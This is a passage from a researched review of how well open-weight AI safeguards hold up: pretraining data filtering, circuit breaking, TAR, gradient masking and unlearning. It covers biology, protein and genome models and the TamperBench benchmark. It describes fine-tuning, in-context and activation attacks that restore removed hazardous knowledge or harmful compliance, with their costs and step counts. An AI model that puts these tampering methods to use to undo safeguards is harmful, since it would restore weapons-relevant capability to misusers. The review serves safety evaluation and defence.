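To test resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers, the source of the test's questions. Each attack lasted about 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens in two passes through the papers. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using low-rank adapters, and reported the average. The final evaluation of TAR stopped at 500 steps, and the longest earlier attack they found in comparable studies lasted 3,000.

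After a small amount of training, the circuit-broken model's hazard score returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models did much better, but EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* reports that scores rose for every model, with the filtered ones still noticeably below the baseline at the end. The summary defines tamper-resistance as staying below that baseline. In Rosati and colleagues' terms, this sets the threshold φ at whatever an unprotected model can do. That standard is lenient, because a filtered model could recover a large part of the missing knowledge and still pass.

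Filtering made the hazardous knowledge slower to acquire, and 10,000 steps of further training were not enough to erase the difference. Casper goes further than these results in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, which quotes him as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The attack also took far less computation than the training it partly undid. It ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours on slightly older hardware. Deng and colleagues' defence was meant to force an attacker to start from scratch. Filtering a language model's training data cannot do this, because the attacker keeps everything else the model has learned and only has to add the missing part.

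The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get. As evidence they cite the $200,000 spent on WMDP, and they suggest that assembling suitable training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers came from a public index of biomedical literature. Truly dangerous information may well be harder to assemble than these papers. The researchers say nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to how much a model learns from it.

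The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* adds a test in which the attacker has some of the removed text. The researchers fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 documents in the annealing data that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. The model remained resistant, and fine-tuning on the WMDP papers was a more effective attack. However, those 80,000 documents are a small part of the more than four million that the weak filter removed from the annealing data. The researchers expect that an attacker who had all the text removed from pretraining would do better. A later section covers a 2026 retest that compares the filtered model with other defences.

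### Harmless fine-tuning

Filtering differed most clearly from circuit breaking when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text from WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, as refusals and unlearning had after unrelated training in earlier studies. The filtered models' hazard scores did not change, even after more than 10,000 steps. A hospital could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on unrelated records without accidentally restoring hazardous knowledge.

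The WikiText test shows that the safeguard survives ordinary use, but it doesn't measure whether the model still learns well. Another check provides some evidence on that. To find out whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that the blocklist flagged.

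| Test | Unfiltered, before and after | Weak filter, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.6 → 45.6 | 33.9 → 35.8 |
| MMLU | 45.7 → 43.6 | 44.7 → 41.6 |
| LAMBADA | 51.9 → 61.6 | 54.1 → 61.7 |
| PIQA | 76.6 → 75.7 | 76.7 → 76.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.2 → 55.7 | 55.8 → 55.7 |

The two models responded similarly, and the gap in hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The filtered model lost about a point more on MMLU, which could be noise. Similar responses are to be expected, since filtering does nothing to the weights that would obstruct later training. Unlike TAR, SEAM or BECON, it shouldn't make an unrelated task harder to learn.

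Filtering makes it harder to teach the model biology, for legitimate users as much as for attackers. A virologist who wants the filtered model to understand viruses has to supply the same missing background as an attacker, and may use some of the same published papers. The slow recovery in the 10,000-step attack is a rough measure of this extra work. The researchers did not fine-tune a filtered model on ordinary biology, so the actual amount is unknown.

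### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models could use hazardous text supplied by the user. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had another language model write a difficult multiple-choice question about each. The closed-book version of the test gave the filtered model only the question, while the open-book version also gave it the abstract, which contained the answer.

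The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had removed particular facts without removing the ability to find answers in a biology paper. That ability is part of the general capability that filtering is supposed to preserve, so the result occurs partly because filtering has so few side effects.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. The researchers point out that if a search tool can retrieve the hazardous text, a person could also find it without the model. A model could still save that person effort by explaining and connecting what they found, but an open-book test with the answer in a single abstract doesn't measure that help. The same property could be useful for closed models, because a company could offer everyone the same filtered model and give only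 trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology.

Circuit breaking covers this gap because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever that text comes from. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no model withstood a combined attack, in which researchers fine-tuned it on hazardous papers and then gave it the abstracts. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, so the filtered model can then take the answer from the abstract.

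Adding circuit breaking also made the filtered models more resistant to two attacks that needed no fine-tuning. One put 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt, and the other targeted the models' internal activations. Filtering alone was weaker than circuit breaking against the sample questions, though it did better on average against prompts found by an automated search. The activation attacks raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not succeed on the completion test.

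Combining filtering with circuit breaking or latent adversarial training can reduce usefulness more than either defence alone. EleutherAI reports that the strong filter with circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice hazard score to 25.0%, but MMLU fell by more than five points to 39.5%, and HellaSwag by more than seven to 48.0%. With the weak filter and latent adversarial training, MMLU was 43.5% and the hazard score was 30.0%.

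The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers to include errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and mixed these into the annealing data. On the multiple-choice test, the models learned slightly more slowly from the fine-tuning attack, but on other tests the false papers often raised the hazard score. Perhaps the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's style to guess better.

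### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of harm than for others. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Knowledge in this sense is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can remove the knowledge. Propensities don't depend on particular facts, so any model that can write fluently can learn to be rude from a few examples.

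O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two models of 1.7 billion weights trained by Maini and colleagues, one of them on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other, but it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be true of propensities but not of scientific facts. The distinction is still a hypothesis, because both models were small and the biology experiments used different data, model sizes and tests.

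If this is right, filtering should work better against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks. Much of what an attacker needs to know about a dangerous pathogen is specific and probably appears in relatively few documents. Breaking into computers depends far more on ordinary knowledge of programming and debugging, which a developer couldn't remove without ruining the model for programmers. The researchers expect their method to apply to other domains, but they tested it only on biology.

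### A decision made before training

A developer has to choose the hazard and define its boundaries before spending most of the training budget. If they find after training that the filter missed a category of documents, they have to train again or fall back on unlearning. Retraining these models would have taken about five days on 128 processors, and a $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining. Retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more. Filtering also can't help with open-weight models that are already public.

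The experiments do not show how filtering works at that larger scale. The researchers stopped training their models at about 50% on the original WMDP biology test and did not train them as assistants. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scores 64.6% on the robust multiple-choice questions, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model here. Filtering therefore had relatively little hazardous knowledge to prevent. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its data, or learn faster from the same 305 million tokens. It might also lose more when a filter removes research papers, because it would have learned more from them.

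## How much legitimate knowledge goes with the hazard

*Deep Ignorance* did not settle how much related knowledge the model lost because of its filter. Other developers have separated hazardous from legitimate material differently, by type of virus or even word by word, and some measured how much legitimate knowledge their models lost.

### A genome model without animal or plant viruses

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released with open weights in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The model predicts which of DNA's four letters comes next, much as a text model predicts the next token. If a mutation makes a sequence much less probable according to the model, natural selection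 has probably tended to remove it, so geneticists can use the model to guess which mutations cause disease.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened both the model's language modelling and its downstream predictions on human viruses. BioNews reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted to write genomes for such viruses. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, the genes that the largest version wrote matched the real ones at 26% to 27% of positions, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four DNA letters. This test is harsh because a workable gene can differ from the natural one in many places.

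Much else stayed usable. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports over 90% accuracy in telling harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

The excluded group is far wider than the hazard, since most viruses of eukaryotes don't infect people. It includes the viruses that plant breeders and vets study, and adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells. A virologist working on dengue gets a much weaker tool for ranking mutations than a geneticist working on BRCA1. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a virus-specific language model, attributes the limited use of Evo and similar models in virology to both technical and biosafety problems.

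### The same exclusion with a control group

No version of Evo 2 was trained on all the viruses, so there is no way to know how good it would have been at them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a different kind of biological model trained with and without viral proteins. They trained ESM-2, a widely used design that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), and their narrowest removed only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11%).

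The filters hardly affected how well the models predicted non-viral proteins. At every model size, the loss on these proteins changed by no more than 0.008, so the probability the model gave to the right amino acid changed by less than 1% on average. On viral proteins, the broad filter raised the loss of the 650-million-weight model by 0.161. The narrow filter raised it by 0.102, nearly two-thirds as much, while removing about a fortieth as much data. The narrow filter's effect also stayed mostly within the virus families it had removed. Filtering by family is evidently much more precise than searching documents for technical terms.

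Precise removal can still miss the hazard. The next table shows how well the largest model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, by virus family. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column shows how the score changed after all viral proteins were removed from the training data.

| Virus family | Best known for | Laboratory datasets | Change in score |
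|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | Dengue, Zika | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae | Influenza | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae | Viruses of bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral datasets | | 31 | −0.124 |

The six retrovirus datasets account for more than half of the overall fall. The change for Flaviviridae could be chance, since there were only three datasets. Predictions for influenza, a pandemic concern, barely changed. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered ESM-2 models were best at retroviruses. In the language-modelling test, too, most of the loss in performance was on human-infecting viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. So the exclusion made the models much less useful to HIV researchers and, on these measures, did little to limit what they could predict about influenza.

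A model that was better at modeling viral proteins might show a different pattern. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 is relatively poor at this, and the damage from filtering grew with model size. They also trained each model only once, and their scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### Two users who want the same repair

Fine-tuning restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost under $80. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that most are public. Fine-tuning also made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, though this loss was much smaller than its gain on viral ones.

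Studies of Evo 2 itself point the same way, but less conclusively. Black and colleagues, whose work Maiwald and colleagues review, found that fine-tuning on excluded genomes could improve some of its dual-use abilities. At least one gain was modest. The fine-tuned model scored 0.6 at picking out variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the seven-billion-weight version before and after fine-tuning on modelling viral sequences and predicting mutation effects and virulence. Scale AI concludes from the results that the excluded knowledge returned with minimal effort or, in some cases, had never fully gone. Neither study could measure what share of the lost ability came back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

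All of these studies count the recovery as a failure of the safeguard, but a vaccine developer would count it as a success. To choose a vaccine that will still work next year, they need to know which mutations let a virus escape the immunity people already have. Someone who wanted to make an outbreak worse would ask the same question, fine-tune on the same public sequences and judge the result by the same score. In the linear theory of model immunization, this is the case where the harmful and legitimate datasets are identical, so the model's developer has no difference to exploit.

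Making the repair more expensive doesn't separate these two users either. At $80, both can afford it. If it cost several million dollars, a pharmaceutical company or a hostile government could still pay, but a university virology group probably couldn't. A higher cost would help by stopping poorly funded misusers, but it would also stop poorly funded virologists. To tell the two apart, a developer has to check who the user is, for instance by giving the full model only to laboratories it has vetted.

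Fine-tuning on permitted data can also bring back part of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model gained from the same training and stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on harmless text left the hazard scores unchanged, but that text was encyclopaedia articles. Non-viral proteins obey the same chemistry as viral ones, so a model can learn much more about viral proteins from them.

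### Filtering weapons text at Anthropic

Text can't be filtered by biological lineage, so a developer has to judge each passage by its content. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained a small language model to score documents for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They then pretrained models with and without the documents that scored above a threshold.

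The filter lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would already score 25%. Corrected for guessing, the unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions correctly and the filtered one about 8%. General knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, which they included because those subjects lie closest to the hazard. That is a good result for usefulness, but they describe the model only as medium-sized, and one with so little hazardous knowledge probably didn't have much advanced biology to lose either. When they filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology suffered most.

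Chen and colleagues also had trouble separating harmful documents from harmless ones. Their most accurate classifier on labelled test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counts as harmful. When they added it as a second check on the small model's decisions, the filtered model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were unlike real web pages. High accuracy on a labelled test set is therefore weak evidence that a filter removes the right documents. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the hazardous knowledge, leaving that to future work.

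### Filtering one token at a time

Filtering training data by whole documents can discard pages of harmless text because of one suspect passage. It can also miss hazardous fragments in the documents it keeps, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens.

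Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to learn anything dangerous, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep knowledge of biology. They labelled the training text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and its neighbours could then count as well, so that the label covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It reads the words on both sides of a token before labelling it, because "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security.

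One use of the labels is loss masking, in which the model reads the medical tokens but receives no gradient from predicting them. The other is removal, in which the model sees a placeholder instead of each medical token.

Both ways of filtering tokens gave a better trade-off than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities. For biology, Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss in one place and a slight loss in another.

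An unfiltered model would need only a seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. These figures describe how little medicine a model learns from the text that remains, but someone who fine-tunes the model brings new text. In the fine-tuning test, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Relearning therefore took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering, which is a large improvement but far smaller than the more than 200-fold difference between the two methods in training computation.

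The effect of scale on relearning is uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered with a smaller fraction of their original training data. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models.

After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. But models trained on filtered data had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Filtering all of medicine would therefore make it hard for a developer who wants a model to discuss strokes freely but be careful about epidemics.

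Separating medicine from biology is also easier than separating hazardous virology from harmless virology, which a weapons filter would have to do to keep a model useful to virologists. Hazardous and harmless sentences in virology share most of their vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's medical test set includes virology, so they did not try to preserve it.

### Keeping the hazard in removable weights

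Every filter makes mistakes, and a model learns from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep the hazardous text in the training data but control which weights learn from it. They reserve a small part of each layer for the hazard and train as follows:

- On text labelled hazardous, they set the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
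- On text they are confident is harmless, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On everything else, they train all the weights normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and the hazardous knowledge should go with them.

The method works well even on text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the hazard. After 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, the remaining weights held as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model gains from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

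A more realistic test of gradient masking used a model of 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the hazard. The test compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The weak filter made the model worse at these three neighbouring subjects even though it removed none of their articles, and the strict filter made it worse still. Gradient masking reduced knowledge of the neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter did but less than the strict one, and it removed more biology knowledge than either.

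Shilov and colleagues' model lost a little general knowledge. An ordinary model could have matched it with 5% less training computation by one analysis and 6% less by another. Running the filters in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the training computation.

The model trained with gradient masking needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject to the level of an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the RMU model needed 13 million. The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of the total), so an attacker facing gradient masking or the strict filter had to supply roughly two-thirds as much. Collecting that much text on a rare hazard could be hard, but training such a small model on it is easy. Shilov and colleagues treat their results as a proof of concept because the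 models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. In every layer, they added separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, a developer can switch any combination of modules on or off, whereas filtering would require a new model for each combination. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology knowledge and a public that should not have it.

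In their main test, on models of 800 million weights, switching a module off removed about as much of its subject as filtering had, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the modules removed much more than filtering did. An ordinary model would need 60% of its training to match the loss of the model with modules on the removed subjects, and 85% to match that of the filtered model, which had therefore lost little. The removed subjects were also about as hard to relearn as after filtering. But the relearning test used only half a million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Shilov and colleagues' attackers needed, and Roland and colleagues expect that anyone with substantially more data could partly recover the subjects.

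Modules help most when the developer keeps the weights. A company can run the full model for the laboratory and the reduced one for everyone else. If it publishes the weights, it has to delete the virology module first, so a vaccine researcher who downloads them gets a model without that knowledge, as with Evo 2. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no method that cleanly separates a hazard from a wanted ability when the two overlap substantially.

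### Computer security and ordinary programming

Computer security is probably the hardest such overlap. The protein models needed data from a virus family to become good at that family, and data from other families helped little. Breaking into computers, however, depends mostly on ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer repairing a program that accepts more input than it has room for has to notice that the input can overflow, and an intruder looks for the same flaw. Defenders also attack their own systems to find the weak points before intruders do. Even if a developer removed every account of a past intrusion from the training data, the model would still learn how programs fail from ordinary code and bug reports.

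A proper test of this would remove a capable model's offensive skill, then measure its hacking, programming and defensive work before and after fine-tuning. No such experiment is known. Li and colleagues' unlearning nearly halved Yi-34B's score on MMLU's computer security questions, but those questions test knowledge of security and involve no programming. TAR's cybersecurity model lost less general knowledge than its biology model, but Qi and colleagues used the biology models when they tested TAR on writing programs.

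Roland and colleagues came closer, because they put cybersecurity research papers in a removable module and left ordinary code in the general training data, which is the right division to try. But they measured only how well the model predicted each kind of text, and didn't test it on coding or attacks. A model without the module would be worse at predicting a security paper, but might be just as good at finding a flaw in a program. They did separate Lisp from other programming languages, but a programming language is easy to recognise, and an exploit can be written in any of them.

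Several unlearning studies each cover part of the problem. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) uses texts about cyberattacks as the material to forget, then tests the model with questions about harmless computer science. Testing each concept separately could reveal damage to neighbouring knowledge that an average would hide, but the questions don't test whether the model can still write software. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) does measure how well models write working programs, after they unlearn 1,916 examples of insecure code in eight languages. However, this unlearning targets a bad habit. Losing it makes the model a better assistant and doesn't in itself make it worse at attacking insecure code that other people wrote.

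*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tried to remove all programming ability from a model while keeping its mathematics. One method deleted selected neurons, and the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons, probably because the two skills share neurons. Two other methods did better, so the skills can be separated to some extent. Still, if programming is this hard to separate from mathematics, malicious programming is unlikely to be easier to separate from other programming.

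Even the standard test mixes the two. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which judged 20 of them to be about nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks what people use to compress files. The model in that study, Google's Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left the other 20 alone, it would score

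(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%.

A defence that pushes the score down to 25% has therefore probably removed too much. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr-7B started at 42.9%. By the same arithmetic, it should have ended at about 28% if it had lost only dangerous knowledge, but it ended at 24.9%. The review covered a small sample, but the result is consistent with the 13 points the same model lost on MMLU's computer security questions.

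## What happens when the defences face the same tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured TAR's resistance by how many hazardous questions the model could answer after an attack. Wang and colleagues measured SEAM's by how confident a classifier was that the model's replies were harmful, and O'Brien and colleagues measured filtering's by the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. Because these measures differ, nobody can use the figures to rank the three defences. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that the developers of four well-known defences had each used a different combination of tests to measure safety and usefulness.

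Even the number of training steps is hard to compare across papers, because the tester chooses how much data each step covers. Attacks on SEAM covered 1,000 examples in 250 steps, or four per step, while the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* covered about 30,000 tokens per step. The learning rate can matter even more. In one comparison described below, the same TAR model withstood 510 steps at a low rate but failed after about 66 at a rate ten times higher, so a developer who tested only the low rate could truthfully report resistance to more than 500 steps.

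### Claims and outside tests

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They found that papers on defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outside researchers tested the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

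One figure counts examples and the other counts steps, so the gap is smaller than it looks. At eight examples per step, 4,000 examples make 500 steps, so some of the claims may agree with the outside tests. But TAR's developers did claim thousands of steps in their first release, and they reduced that to hundreds after Qi and colleagues' retest. Casper and colleagues add that defences that do last tend to remove much of a model's general knowledge and fluency. They also doubt that requiring more steps would stop many people, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

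### TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench mostly measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not what it knows. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct protected by defences including TAR and circuit breaking, with weights that the defences' developers had published.

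Six of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and one of the six uses examples in French. Two fine-tune it on harmless passages from books. The last alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights.

For each pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. The attack on the prompt's representation took too much computation for a search, so it ran with fixed settings. A grader then scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

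Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size gave no protection: in smaller trials, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93. Even with the book passages, the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35.

### How the 10% rule shapes the result

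An attack is of little use if the model complies with harmful requests but answers incoherently. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this rule, the settings that looked most harmful for one Qwen model reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The rule also means that a model ruined by harmful training counts as a successful defence, which is the result that methods such as SEAM aim for.

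The 10% limit is relative to each model's own score after any defence, so a model whose score the defence has already lowered is allowed a smaller drop. The undefended Llama model scored about 45% and could fall to 40.5%, a loss of about 25 questions on the 560-question test. The TAR model scored about 18% and could fall only to 16.2%, a loss of about 10 questions. A change that small could easily be due to chance, so the rule may have excluded some workable attacks on TAR.

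It also means that the harmfulness score doesn't reflect how much ability the model lost to the defence itself. A protected model that has lost nearly all its ability can still count as successfully tampered with if it complies with harmful requests and doesn't get much worse during the attack. By the researchers' own reasoning, such a model would be little help to an attacker. It would also be little help to anyone else, so its MMLU-Pro score before the attack matters as much as its harmfulness score afterwards.

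The search introduces a bias in the other direction, because the program looked for the most harmful settings and applied the 10% limit only when choosing among the finished trials. Searching from the start for models that were both harmful and capable might have found stronger attacks within the limit.

MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable guide to some other abilities. When they fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An attack or a defence could therefore damage related biology knowledge without breaking the rule.

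### What the protected models had lost

Of the five published defences, TAR held up best. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. After harmful tampering, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

TAR also reduced the model's usefulness the most. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 45% to 18%, partly because 22% of its responses did not give a letter as instructed. When a language model judged the content of the answers instead, the score rose to 24%. After a correction for guessing, the undefended model scored about 39% and the TAR model about 16%, a loss of nearly three-fifths. The loss was about three-tenths on Tamirisa and colleagues' own MMLU figures, so the damage looks about twice as large on the harder test.

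CRL, a defence that groups a model's representations of harmful prompts together, kept the model's MMLU-Pro score near 45%. The defended model's average harmfulness was 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after harmful fine-tuning. Based on these results, a developer might use CRL to reduce accidental loss of refusals, but not to stop an attacker.

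Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, mostly with the settings the defence's developers had recommended. Booster, CRL and two others each left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Two more defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing. Harmful fine-tuning still brought the models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. The comparison may be unfair to CTRL, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, and the researchers suggest that CTRL's settings or data may need adjusting. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning, so they may not have intended the model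 to work well without it. Such a model would suit a company that fine-tunes every model it sells, but not someone who wants to use a downloaded model straight away.

Better settings helped against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the training data was harmful. With Booster tuned, one Qwen model's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07, down from 0.56. Tuning also reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the loss on MMLU-Pro from applying Booster fell from 14 points to 8, which is still large for a model that started at about 45%. No version of Booster or TAR kept the harmfulness score below 0.82 against full-strength harmful fine-tuning.

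### Unlearned knowledge

TamperBench's results are weak evidence about hazardous knowledge, because a model can comply with a request for help with a weapon and still get the science wrong. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested knowledge directly. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to suppress the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, then tried five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that altered the model's weights or internal activations.

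To choose the best version from each method, they combined the removal of hazardous knowledge and the loss of usefulness in one score:

S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25).

W and W′ are the WMDP scores before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the score expected from guessing. U and U′ are weighted averages of three usefulness tests. Half the weight goes to MT-Bench, the conversation test used earlier on TAR. A perfect method would score 1, and the original model scores 0. Circuit breaking had the highest score, 0.96, and TAR the lowest, 0.09.

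The table shows five of the eight methods. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is another unlearning method. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology, before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
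| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, and 16 steps were enough to undo state-of-the-art methods. ELM and circuit breaking had looked almost perfect before the attacks, but models treated with them regained all or nearly all of the hazardous score. Their unlearning scores don't reflect this, because the formula leaves out what happens after release.

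TAR was the only one of the eight methods to stay below 50%. Corrected for guessing, its score on the hazardous questions was about 15% after the strongest attack, compared with about 60% for the original model before any attack. But its MT-Bench score of 1.2 means it could barely hold a conversation, and Che and colleagues found that it struggled with basic fluency. None of the eight produced both lasting resistance and a usable model.

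Resisting fine-tuning also does nothing to stop misuse that needs no fine-tuning, such as giving the model hazardous papers to read.

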